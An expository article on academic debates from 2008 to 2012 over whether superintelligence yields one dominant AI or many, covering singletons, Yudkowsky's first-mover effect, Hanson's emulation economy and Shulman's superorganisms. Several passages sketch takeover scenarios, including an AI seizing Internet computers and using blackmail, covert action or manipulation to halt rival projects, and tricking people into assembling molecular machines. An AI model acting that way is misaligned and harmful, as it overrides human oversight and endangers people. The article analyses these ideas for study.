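# One Dominant AI or Many: Academic Discussions of Superintelligence, 2008 to 2012

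## The question and its terms before 2008

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the human level. Between 2008 and 2012 it became a subject of academic papers by a small group of philosophers, economists and computer scientists. Nobody had built such a system, so they argued about what would happen if somebody did, and above all about whether people could keep control of it. Much of the argument depended on whether the future would be decided by one dominant system or by a population of AIs, trading and competing with one another, perhaps alongside computer copies of human minds. Some of the writers debated this question openly, while others passed over it.

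Much of the vocabulary for this discussion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who wrote on the subject in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took it up in the 1990s.

### Good's first machine

Later authors start from an argument that Good (1965) made in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one.

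Good drew the conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He attached a condition: the machine has to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the paragraph, condition included, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that gave the subject its popular name. (Vinge's "singularity" is the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the upheaval that follows. It is easy to confuse with "singleton", a word discussed below, which has to do with who is in charge.)

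Good's paragraph discusses only the first ultraintelligent machine and whether it is docile. It does not consider a second machine that somebody else might finish a year later. His reasoning also applies to several machines, because if ten laboratories each built one in the same month, each of the ten could design better ones. In the article's abstract, Good used the plural, predicting that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. If any such machines are built, one will be first, but the paragraph does not argue that being first brings lasting power.

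Good compared the machine with any one person. A machine could meet that standard and still be weaker than a large company or an army, since both put thousands of people to work at once. The intelligence explosion might then make it stronger than everyone, if it goes fast enough and far enough before others catch up.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had directly addressed whether there would be one machine or several. He imagined researchers first building a machine with no more potential than a small lizard, then spending many times as much to match a human baby, and a little more to match a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he suggested letting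 it improve itself, for example by growing. This would result in one machine rather than a series of separate machines.

Good also expected machines to communicate with each other far better than human committees can, so well that they could act as a single machine. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He nevertheless thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. And if America and Russia each built one? Then the two machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". Good called this a possible route to world government. (His guess for when all this would happen was 1978.)

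The tone is playful, but much of the argument depends on the assumption behind the word "presumably." Two machines that communicate quickly can learn each other's aims without coming to share them. An American machine and a Russian machine with opposed aims could exchange messages at any speed and still have good reason to stay apart or fight. Good mentioned the danger of conflict but dropped it within a few lines, without explaining why the merger would be more likely.

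### Superintelligences and uploads

By the late 1990s Bostrom was asking for a "philosophy of superintelligence". *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) defined a superintelligence as a cognitive system that drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. The definition deliberately leaves open what the system is made of, and includes neural networks, enhanced human brains and large interconnected computer networks. The last of these raises Good's puzzle again, because a large network can be counted as one system or as many machines.

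Bostrom wrote of superintelligences in the plural and listed questions about how they might relate to each other. He asked whether people could use one to control another, and whether all of them would reach the same conclusions on scientific and philosophical matters or disagree as much as humans do. He also asked how anyone could tell them apart if they could "communicate and fuse and subdivide with enormous speed". He offered these questions as a research agenda and did not try to answer them.

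The same essay describes uploading: scanning the synaptic structure of a human brain and simulating it on a supercomputer. The result is more precisely called a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Some authors call it an "upload" and others an "em". Bostrom thought that replicas of the best human brains, running several orders of magnitude faster than the originals, might be one way to reach superintelligence. He added that speed alone would not be enough, since the outside world would seem a million times slower to a mind running a million times faster.

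Emulations matter to the question of one or many because they are software, which anybody with enough hardware can copy. A scan of one gifted engineer could become a million engineers, all starting with the same memories and attachments. A population of emulations might therefore vary greatly or hardly at all, depending on how many different people were scanned and whose copies sold best.

### Singletons

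Bostrom (1998) defined a "singleton" as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain it. The term seems to have come up first in discussions among enthusiasts. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom gave his definition on 8 September, in an email headed "List of Zone Barriers (Re: Vinge)". It is the earliest surviving definition that is easy to find, but the email is probably not the first use of the term, because it points readers to an unfinished paper on the subject.

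Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the singularity and later one of the main writers on AI risk, had taken the idea to imply a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom corrected him, replying that a singleton could run a tooth-and-claw ecology inside itself if it chose to. In a second email, on 22 November, Bostrom admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition, but he was sure that a singleton need not have a single mind. It might contain a great many independent minds, such as human ones. He meant something closer to efficiency on a global scale, in which the world does not waste its resources in a race between rivals. The hypothesis did not specify what the efficiency would be for.

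Later authors cite the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. It defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. This definition is stricter than the 1998 version, which a power without rivals would have met even if it could not govern its own territory. Under the 2005 definition, a world government on Earth would also not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere.

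A singleton does not have to involve an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a "transcending upload", an uploaded person who becomes superintelligent through enhancement and then achieves world domination. Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. In the other, a moral code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on one another, everyone else has an interest in joining, and the code spreads worldwide. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across a whole society.

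A singleton also need not be hostile, or even noticeable. A superintelligent one might only guarantee security in the background, where its inhabitants would hardly detect it in daily life. Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. All of them can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that wastes resources everyone could have used. The drawback is that everyone depends on a single system. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of those remedies exists under a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

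Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His support for this is fairly thin. He cited a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and some technologies that would help central control, such as reliable lie detection, though he noted that cryptography might hinder it. The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the concept is broad enough to include a singleton formed by a treaty, a shared morality or a conquering machine.

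The case most relevant to the AI papers is a machine that conquers the world. Bostrom called a singleton a plausible outcome when a single agency gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom. Such an agency could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Elsewhere in the note he wrote of a "decisive technological advantage", but he did not use the now common term "decisive strategic advantage". That term is the title of a chapter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it means a lead in capability large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

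A decisive advantage is a position that someone holds for a time, while a singleton is a political order, and either can exist without the other. The holder of an advantage might decline to use it, or hesitate until it is gone. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not turn that monopoly into world rule, though it is debatable whether the monopoly was ever large enough to be decisive. A world federation that grew out of treaties would be a singleton even if no member had ever had a decisive advantage over the rest.

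### Four questions in one

With these terms in hand, "one dominant AI or many?" comes apart into four questions:

- Does one project pull far ahead, or does progress spread?
- How many independent superhuman decision-makers remain afterwards?
- Do copies with the same goals count as one agent or as many?
- How large is the gap in power between AIs and humans?

Whether a project pulls ahead depends on how fast it improves compared with how fast its rivals can copy, buy or rediscover what it has learned. If it improves much faster than they can catch up, the result is a local takeoff, in which an intelligence explosion inside one project outgrows the rest of the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends mainly on the first mind to cross a key threshold, while Hanson expected a competitive economy of emulations.

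Whether one competitor gains a decisive lead does not settle how many decision-makers remain at the end of the race. Bostrom wrote that an agency with such a lead could hold the others back, but it would have to want to and act in time. Progress that spreads evenly may still end in one decision-maker if the rivals sign an enforceable treaty or, like Good's American and Russian machines, choose to merge.

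Copies make it hard to count AIs. I. J. Good judged whether several machines were really one by how tightly they communicated. Shared goals are a better test, but goals that sound the same can conflict. Two copies of a chess program, one playing White and the other Black, run the same code but work against each other. Two copies of a selfish person would each want to survive, and would conflict if only one could. Later authors considered copies that do cooperate, even sacrificing themselves for the group.

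The gap between AIs and humans is a separate question from the gaps among AIs. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, raised it in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), and his argument does not depend on how many machines there are. He held that ethics rests on a social contract that has gradually moved toward human equality, and that intelligent machines threaten this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among members of society. People have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them, but they can design the motives of machines, so Hibbard called for a political movement to regulate those motives.

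Many rival AIs would not necessarily leave room for people, even if they kept each other in check, because the number of AIs is separate from the gap in ability between AIs and people. Suppose that a thousand companies each own one superhuman AI. The AIs are about equally capable, no two are copies, and each pursues its own aims. No project has pulled ahead, and there is no singleton. Any AI that tries to seize everything meets 999 opponents. But the AIs write the contracts and run the factories and the armed forces, faster and better than any human could follow. The balance among them does not oblige them to leave people a share, just as the balance of power among the European empires did not protect the peoples they colonised.

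If a thousand AIs agreed on a common authority to enforce their bargains with one another, the world would become a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but humans would be as powerless as before.

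## 2008: Yudkowsky's first mover and Hanson's competing economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson each published an account of what would follow once machines could think as well as people, and later papers drew on both. They agreed that the change could be extremely fast but disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Late that year they debated this in a long series of blog posts.

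### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is mostly about what he called Friendly AI, an AI that wants to benefit people and would not choose to harm them. He drafted it in 2006 for a volume on global catastrophic risks, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He discussed the number of AIs near the end, where he asked what sort of effort could keep people safe.

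He sorted possible efforts by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone at all defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries. A local strategy needs only a small group with enough money and talent, and Yudkowsky thought this kind ordinarily the most practical, since raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than changing the politics of the world. Which kind could work for AI depends on how much harm one AI can do and how well others can defend against it. He described four cases:

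| Case | What a hostile AI can do | What a Friendly AI can do | Which AIs must be Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A Friendly majority can protect people from a hostile minority | Most of them |
| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A single Friendly AI, working with people, can hold off any number of hostile ones | One |
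| First mover | The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold can keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | The first |
| Unanimous | One AI can destroy humanity even when Friendly AIs are protecting it | No AI can stop people from building more AIs | All of them, for ever |

So Yudkowsky did consider worlds with many AIs, and in two of the four cases people can survive a hostile one. He thought that anyone who expected such a world was usually picturing an AI as an exceptionally gifted human. The unanimous case is hopeless. If people keep building AIs and any one of them can be fatal, sooner or later a fatal one turns up, just as the ace of clubs does when you keep dealing from a deck. (He considered this balance of powers unlikely.)

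Yudkowsky calls the third case the first-mover effect. In this case, the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to reach some key threshold of intelligence. He assumes that this mind can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. He also assumes that a Friendly one can prevent a hostile AI from coming into existence or from harming people, or can secure the survival of intelligent life from Earth in some other way.

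This definition is about whose goals decide the future, and allows for any number of minds. A singleton could include many AIs if a Friendly first mover let them exist, or even created them, and stepped in only when one became dangerous.

Yudkowsky gave three examples, each with a different threshold:

- **Self-improvement that sustains itself.** An AI passes this point and becomes superintelligent within weeks or less. AI projects are so few that no second AI gets as far before the first is strong enough to overcome all opposition.
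- **Fast physical tools.** AI-1 solves the protein folding problem three days before AI-2, and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it. It can now act on the physical world so quickly that it can potentially shut down AI-2's work before that work bears fruit.
- **A resource that only one AI can hold.** The first AI to absorb the Internet's computers can potentially keep all others out. It then uses economic power, covert action, blackmail or its skill at manipulating people to slow or stop other projects, and nobody catches up.

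The race between AI-1 and AI-2 matters most for the question of one system or many, because it involves no local takeoff. AI-2 narrows the gap from three days to six hours by the second milestone. It still loses, because AI-1 reaches a point where a lead of a few hours gives it enough time to act against its rival, and it does. Evidence that AI projects tend to run close together would therefore count against Yudkowsky's first example but not against this one.

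But the example depends heavily on nanotechnology. In one route Yudkowsky sketched, the AI works out which DNA sequences yield proteins with the right shapes and emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. It then gets somebody to mix the vials they send, by payment or trickery. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about a week, and said the scenario was just something he had thought of. If the laboratory steps took months of trial and error, AI-2 would have time to finish too, or to warn somebody. A six-hour lead is enough only if the last step is very quick and the losing AI cannot hide or strike back.

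### Why one AI might leap ahead

Self-sustaining improvement depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons in the reactor was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, but it would have died out if the ratio had been 0.9994.

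The corresponding number for an AI, k, is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.9994, a single improvement starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k), or about 1,670, improvements in total before it stops. If k is 1.0006, the average number of new improvements per round keeps growing, doubling about every 1,150 rounds. Fermi's physicists had added their material slowly and steadily, and programmers might add to an AI the same way for years and see little result until k passed one.

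The reactor example illustrates well how gradual work can have an abrupt result, but it gives no reason to expect k to stay above one for an AI. A reactor's materials and layout fix its k until someone changes them. An AI would presumably make the easiest improvements first, and as those ran out, each improvement would lead to fewer others.

Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. Natural selection had acted more or less steadily on the ancestors of humans for millions of years. A human has about three times as much brain as a chimpanzee and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the part just behind the forehead. That modest difference in anatomy took one species "from caves to skyscrapers", and Yudkowsky called *Homo sapiens* a first mover. Chimpanzees were close behind by the standards of evolution but got none of the technology. He added that an AI could gain a great deal of hardware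 overnight, by taking over machines on the Internet or by attracting investors with a promising demonstration.

Yudkowsky assigned most of the probability to sharp jumps in intelligence, though he would not give a narrow range. He listed three reasons for assuming that jumps could be arbitrarily large: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building an AI they do not understand, and such jumps seemed to him probable in the real world. The first two are reasons to plan for such jumps rather than reasons to believe they will happen.

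Much of his case for concentrating on the first AI is of this second kind. He argued that a bridge strong enough for trucks will also carry cars, so an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden leap should also stay Friendly if progress is slow. But a plan that relies on slow progress fails completely if there is a first mover. If no leap came, people could switch to making sure most AIs were Friendly.

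The bridge comparison works well for speed but less well for the number of AIs. In a world of many AIs, a Friendly one would have to bargain with rivals and perhaps compete with others that devote no resources to human welfare. Being safe with absolute power would not prepare it for that. The research would still have been useful, but it would have left out part of the problem.

### Hanson's growth arithmetic

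Hanson's position grew out of economic history. In *Economics of the Singularity*, written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson (2008) treated the past as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Foragers increased from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans in 2 million years, doubling roughly every quarter of a million years. The doubling time fell to about 900 years after the start of farming and has been about 15 years under industry. By Hanson's figures, farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 60-fold.

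If another speed-up of similar size is coming, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between about three weeks (dividing by 250) and three months (dividing by 60). The article prints "a week to a month", which is shorter than its own figures imply. The estimates for the distant past are rough, but the answer does not depend much on them. With doubling times of 100,000, 1,000 and 15 years, the two past speed-ups would be 100-fold and 67-fold, and the next doubling time would be about two to three months.

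Hanson calculated that the change would also arrive quickly. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. Within two more years, it might have grown a million-fold.

This pattern has two transitions. Hanson said that it would be foolish to expect every such pattern to continue, but also pretty foolish to ignore the ones we see. Two cases justify about that much confidence. The arithmetic shows that extremely fast growth need not involve a single dominant machine, since nobody owned the farming economy or the industrial one. It doesn't explain why growth should speed up again, so Hanson needed to identify a cause.

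### An economy of copied workers

He looked for the cause in labour. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. An innovation that changed only one sector could not transform the whole. Even radical nanotechnology, Hanson wrote, would only cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy. (Yudkowsky had let a six-hour lead in nanotechnology decide the fate of the world. Hanson was valuing it as a way to make goods, and Yudkowsky as a weapon.)

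Hanson thought whole brain emulation offered the best chance of reaching advanced machine intelligence within a century, because engineers would not have to understand the mind. They would need a detailed scan of one brain and a good model of each type of neuron part. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Training would also become cheap, because a firm could train a few emulations intensively and copy the best.

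Cheaper machines have always replaced people at some tasks and made them more valuable at the tasks that remain. Cars put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of the machinists and designers who made cars. Hanson pictured machines as a rising sea and tasks as a landscape, with the tasks that suit humans best on the highest ground. So far the water had covered little of the land, and most workers had gained. Emulations would be about as good as people at nearly everything, which makes the land a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood almost all of it at once.

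Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Firms could make a worker far more quickly than parents and schools can raise one. The cost of a worker would fall with the cost of computing, which had long been falling faster than the economy grew. And as more people used and studied computers, computers would improve faster. Hanson stressed that the forecast depends only on machines that do most mental work as well as people do, not on how fast machine intelligence increases.

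The same copying drives wages down. If an emulation earns ten times what its hardware costs to run, its owner makes another copy and collects the difference, and so do the owners of similar emulations. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage, until the wage just covers the hardware and further copying is no longer profitable. Hanson expected emulations to earn about enough for the rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power, the odd spare part and a network connection, which is too little for a human to live on. Total wealth would rise very fast, but the number of minds would rise faster, so wealth per mind would fall.

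People would have to live on what they owned. Land, and businesses that built or supplied machines, would gain value about as fast as the economy grew, and Hanson thought even a small share of this wealth should let a person live comfortably. He did not say what would happen to people who owned nothing.

He also thought that emulations integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. He argued that few differences between humans lead to war. Short people do not plot to murder tall people, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars happen between separate nations and ethnic groups. The comparison is somewhat too reassuring, since there are rich and poor people of every height. In Hanson's economy, nearly all the poor would be machines, and those living off investments would mostly be human. Human societies have often fought over that kind of division.

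### Who would own the copies

The argument that cheap copying would lower wages to subsistence assumes that many owners compete. A company with the only good scan could make fewer copies and charge more for each. Hanson did consider that governments might try to ban or restrict emulations, but he thought such rules would need "global and draconian enforcement" because the wealth on offer would otherwise create a vast black market. That reasoning about legal restrictions doesn't cover a shortage created by a private monopoly. His assumption that strong security would prevent bootleg copies would also make such a monopoly easier to maintain.

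Hanson did expect concentration in the market for minds. Investors would choose the few humans most likely to work hard and cooperate through a short and bleak life, then copy the emulations with the best records. He predicted "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects", which resembles Yudkowsky's language but refers only to this market. The population might come to consist mainly of trillions of copies of each of a few very docile people. An economy could therefore have thousands of competing firms but little variety among its workers.

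Hanson mentioned the idea that one machine could make a series of improvements by itself, unnoticed, within a week, and then take over the world. He called this and several other routes to machine intelligence "interesting but unlikely to come to pass anytime soon". He did not argue against the idea directly, but an earlier passage in the article contains part of an argument. He wrote that most improvements are small and come more from builders and users than from research laboratories. A large gain in one component usually does little for the whole device. The more parts a system has, the more smoothly it should improve, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. It follows that one machine working alone would miss most sources of improvement.

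Yudkowsky's chapter contains a reply of sorts to the emulation economy, though he wrote it before the article appeared. He imagined a world with many AIs at about the human level, and compared it to a conflict between an AI tribe and a human tribe, which the AIs might win by war or by dominating the economy. He doubted that AI would cross the gap from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at human genius. Emulations have a reason to start at the human level, since they are copies of humans, but Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that they would come first. Scanning a brain neuron by neuron would probably take advanced nanotechnology, which would also make desktop computers with more processing power than all human brains combined. Researchers would by then have spent years studying detailed pictures of working neural circuits, and somebody would already have used that knowledge and computing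 power to build an AI.

Yudkowsky compared improving an uploaded brain to enlarging a living bird until it was as big and as fast as a Boeing 747, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable, and argued that building the 747 would be easier. This is a strong argument about improving emulations, which requires understanding how thought works. It is weaker against Hanson, whose economy runs on unimproved copies and needs only a scan, a model of each neuron part and enough hardware. The two still disagree about which technology will be ready first, and much of their disagreement about whether there will be one dominant AI or many follows from that. An emulation economy would begin with minds that are well understood as workers and easy to price, while an AI written from scratch might begin with a discovery that only one group has.

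### The blog debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from the blog *Overcoming Bias*. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.) Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by imagining a company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company planned to keep the improved versions to itself and use them to make better ones until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

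The next day Hanson offered a real case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their builders make better tools. His team built such tools, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson could think of nobody who had come closer to carrying out UberTool's plan. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and others spread its ideas. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have saved the project, because beyond a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to fear that a small team of AIs will improve itself and take over the world.

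Engelbart's failure is good evidence about teams of people with better tools, but Yudkowsky answered that an AI differs in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's team produced a better way to edit text, but the same human brains then had to design the next tool. An AI that improves itself produces a better designer. Yudkowsky thought that this, together with the way early gains make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

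Hanson then listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in any field will outdo the rest. The gap will be wide if past success brings further success, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the winner can easily seize and defend a valuable resource. It will be narrower if competitors buy inputs from one another, since the winner's gains then go partly to its suppliers. It will also be narrower if competitors can see and copy what the others are doing, which common standards make easier.

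Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list once Hanson had reworded a sentence about friendliness. He had objected to calling a dominant AI unfriendly by definition, because a mind more powerful than all others might not want to order anyone around. He added that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance. He also argued that competitors are more likely to share what they learn if they have the same values and see steady profits in the work instead of a single grand prize. This was why he thought Engelbart would give away the mouse, while AI projects with opposed aims would keep their secrets. His last addition was that an AI that has taken over poorly defended computers on the Internet can keep other AIs off them, whereas several people can use the same good design.

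By the fourth day of posting, Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agreed on which factors would decide the matter, but disagreed about how those factors would turn out for AI. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and was not convinced that AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

### When does a lead grow?

Compounding alone does not widen a project's relative lead. If one project is twice as capable as its rival and both double in capability every month, then after ten months each is 1,024 times as capable as it was, and the leader is still twice as capable as its rival. To pull away, the more capable system has to grow at a higher percentage rate.

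Suppose that the relative growth rate is proportional to capability. Then dA/dt = cA², where A is capability, t is time and c is a constant. The solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − cA₀t), where A₀ is the starting level. Let the leader start at 2 and the rival at 1. As t approaches 1/(2c), the leader's capability grows without limit, while the rival's approaches only 2, the leader's starting level. No real machine can reach infinite capability, so the equation must fail at some point before then. But if something like it holds for long enough, a modest lead turns into a local takeoff.

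If a rival can copy whatever the leader could do some time L ago, and capability doubles in every period T, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a three-month lag puts the leader about 1 percent ahead. With a doubling time of three months, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2, and with three weeks, by a factor of 18. Under Hanson's own forecast, small delays therefore give the leader a large advantage. To hold the gap to 1 percent when the economy doubles every three weeks, rivals would have to copy everything within about nine hours. Fast minds would presumably be fast at copying and spying too, but Hanson's argument depends on copying speeding up along with everything else, and the history of farming and industry cannot show that it would.

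He also has to explain why he expects many leaks in the debate but strong security in the article. These claims are partly compatible. A firm can guard the file that holds its best engineer while its products and former employees reveal how it trained that engineer. An AI project could likewise keep its finished system secure while its general methods spread. The size of its lead would then depend on whether most of the value is in the methods or in the finished system.

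Both argued from history. Hanson granted that some past innovations had been winner-take-all, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. In farming and industry, success varied much less between competitors. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which seemed to him a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two previous occasions when something had taken over the world. He excluded farming and industry, and presumably meant the origin of life and the human brain.

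Chimpanzees lived on the same continent as early humans but could not copy them, because they lacked the brains to use what they saw. One farming village could copy another because the villagers had the same abilities and could talk. Rival AI laboratories resemble the villages as long as human researchers do the inventing, since those researchers can read the same papers and change jobs. The laboratories would start to resemble humans and chimpanzees if one laboratory's AI made discoveries that only an equally advanced AI could use. That laboratory would still have to trade with its suppliers of chips and electricity until its AI could do without them.

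### What reached academic print

Yudkowsky's chapter presented the first-mover effect, with its assumptions and examples, in a book from a major university press. He thanked Hanson, among others, for comments. But the chapter came before the debate, so it does not address UberTool or the argument from thousands of small insights. Hanson's growth arithmetic appeared in a magazine, but *Economics of brain emulation* (Hanson, 2008) presented the emulation economy in the scholarly proceedings of a London conference on engineering future people.

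The first-mover effect had appeared in an Oxford University Press book, but the detailed case against a local takeoff remained on a blog. Anybody writing a paper in 2009 had to cite blog posts and their comments for some of the best objections to the effect.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion, which returned to Hanson's historical comparison, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, published the posts and a transcript of the debate as a book.

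The same book contains *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a technical report from the institute. Yudkowsky identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to develop better computers and methods. If those returns stay high, k stays above one and a leader may pull away, but if they fall quickly, rivals have time to catch up. He agreed with the researcher Anders Sandberg that there had been very little attempt to formalize Good's argument, and he posed the size of these returns as an open question.

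## 2009 to 2012: whether copies of one mind are many agents or one

Hanson thought that an emulation economy might end up consisting mainly of trillions of copies of a few docile people, and he still expected it to be competitive. That would be true if each copy acted in its own interest. Between 2009 and 2012, several authors argued that copies might instead work for their group, even when that meant accepting their own deletion, in which case a trillion emulations could act like a handful of agents or like one.

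### Copies as separate people

The picture of separate copies goes back to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A mind and its copy are identical at the moment of copying, and then diverge as their experiences differ. A person who made copies at many different times would have relatives of every degree of similarity, and the law would have to decide which of them to punish for a crime that one had committed. Some families of copies might be very loyal, Hanson thought, while others "might fight constantly". He even expected a member of a million-copy family to try especially hard to be different, including in values. (His evidence was that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart.)

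He did allow for cooperation within a family. Its members might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control the price of their labour, and lenders might turn away anyone whose copy had purposely defaulted on a loan. But members of a cartel also make such agreements while keeping their own separate interests.

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson pointed out that the most-copied workers would be the poorest emulations if counted individually, but the richest if counted as clans of copies. Hughes did not know which count was right, and wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies. Hanson leaned toward treating copies separately because they would diverge quickly, though he thought nobody should be very confident about this. Hughes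 agreed, except where a tight network kept the copies from developing separate selves.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on digital minds, took up that exception in an email to the Extropians list, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (Sotala, 2009). He compared a society to the crew of an airliner. When flight control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots overhear it and start adjusting before the captain has finished talking. Emulations could share information far faster by linking their minds directly. Copies could do this sooner than other emulations, because a method for linking two copies would soon work for the whole family. Sotala also thought that copies could trust each other as much as they trust themselves, and that linked families would therefore outcompete individuals.

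Similarity helps an agent predict what its exact copy will do, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to trust the copy. For example, a miser who meets his copy knows how badly it wants his savings, and he has no reason to give it access to them.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) made the case for united copies in much more detail. Shulman was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Their minds need not be linked, but each member must be willing to be deleted when the group would do better without it.

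Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would lead them to agree to be deleted. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories and character, rather than being the same individual. Someone who accepts this might see deletion, if yesterday's backup takes over, as no more serious than forgetting a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman noted that the question was only about surviving through a successor, not through a fellow copy.

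Other people might accept deletion without believing that they survive it. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Even somebody who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to want them united. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, she will usually get more of what she wants when B and C care equally about each other. So she would want to change her descendants to make them do so, and Shulman thought she could learn how from experiments on copies.

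Values can also shift after copying, as Hanson had said. Shulman's answer was to stop any copy from living long enough to change:

1. The group saves the state of an emulation whose motives it likes.
2. It runs copies of that state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software directly, until it has a clear picture of their loyalties.
3. It puts as many copies as it needs to work.
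4. Each copy consents to deletion after a limited time, before its experiences can change its values, and a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it.

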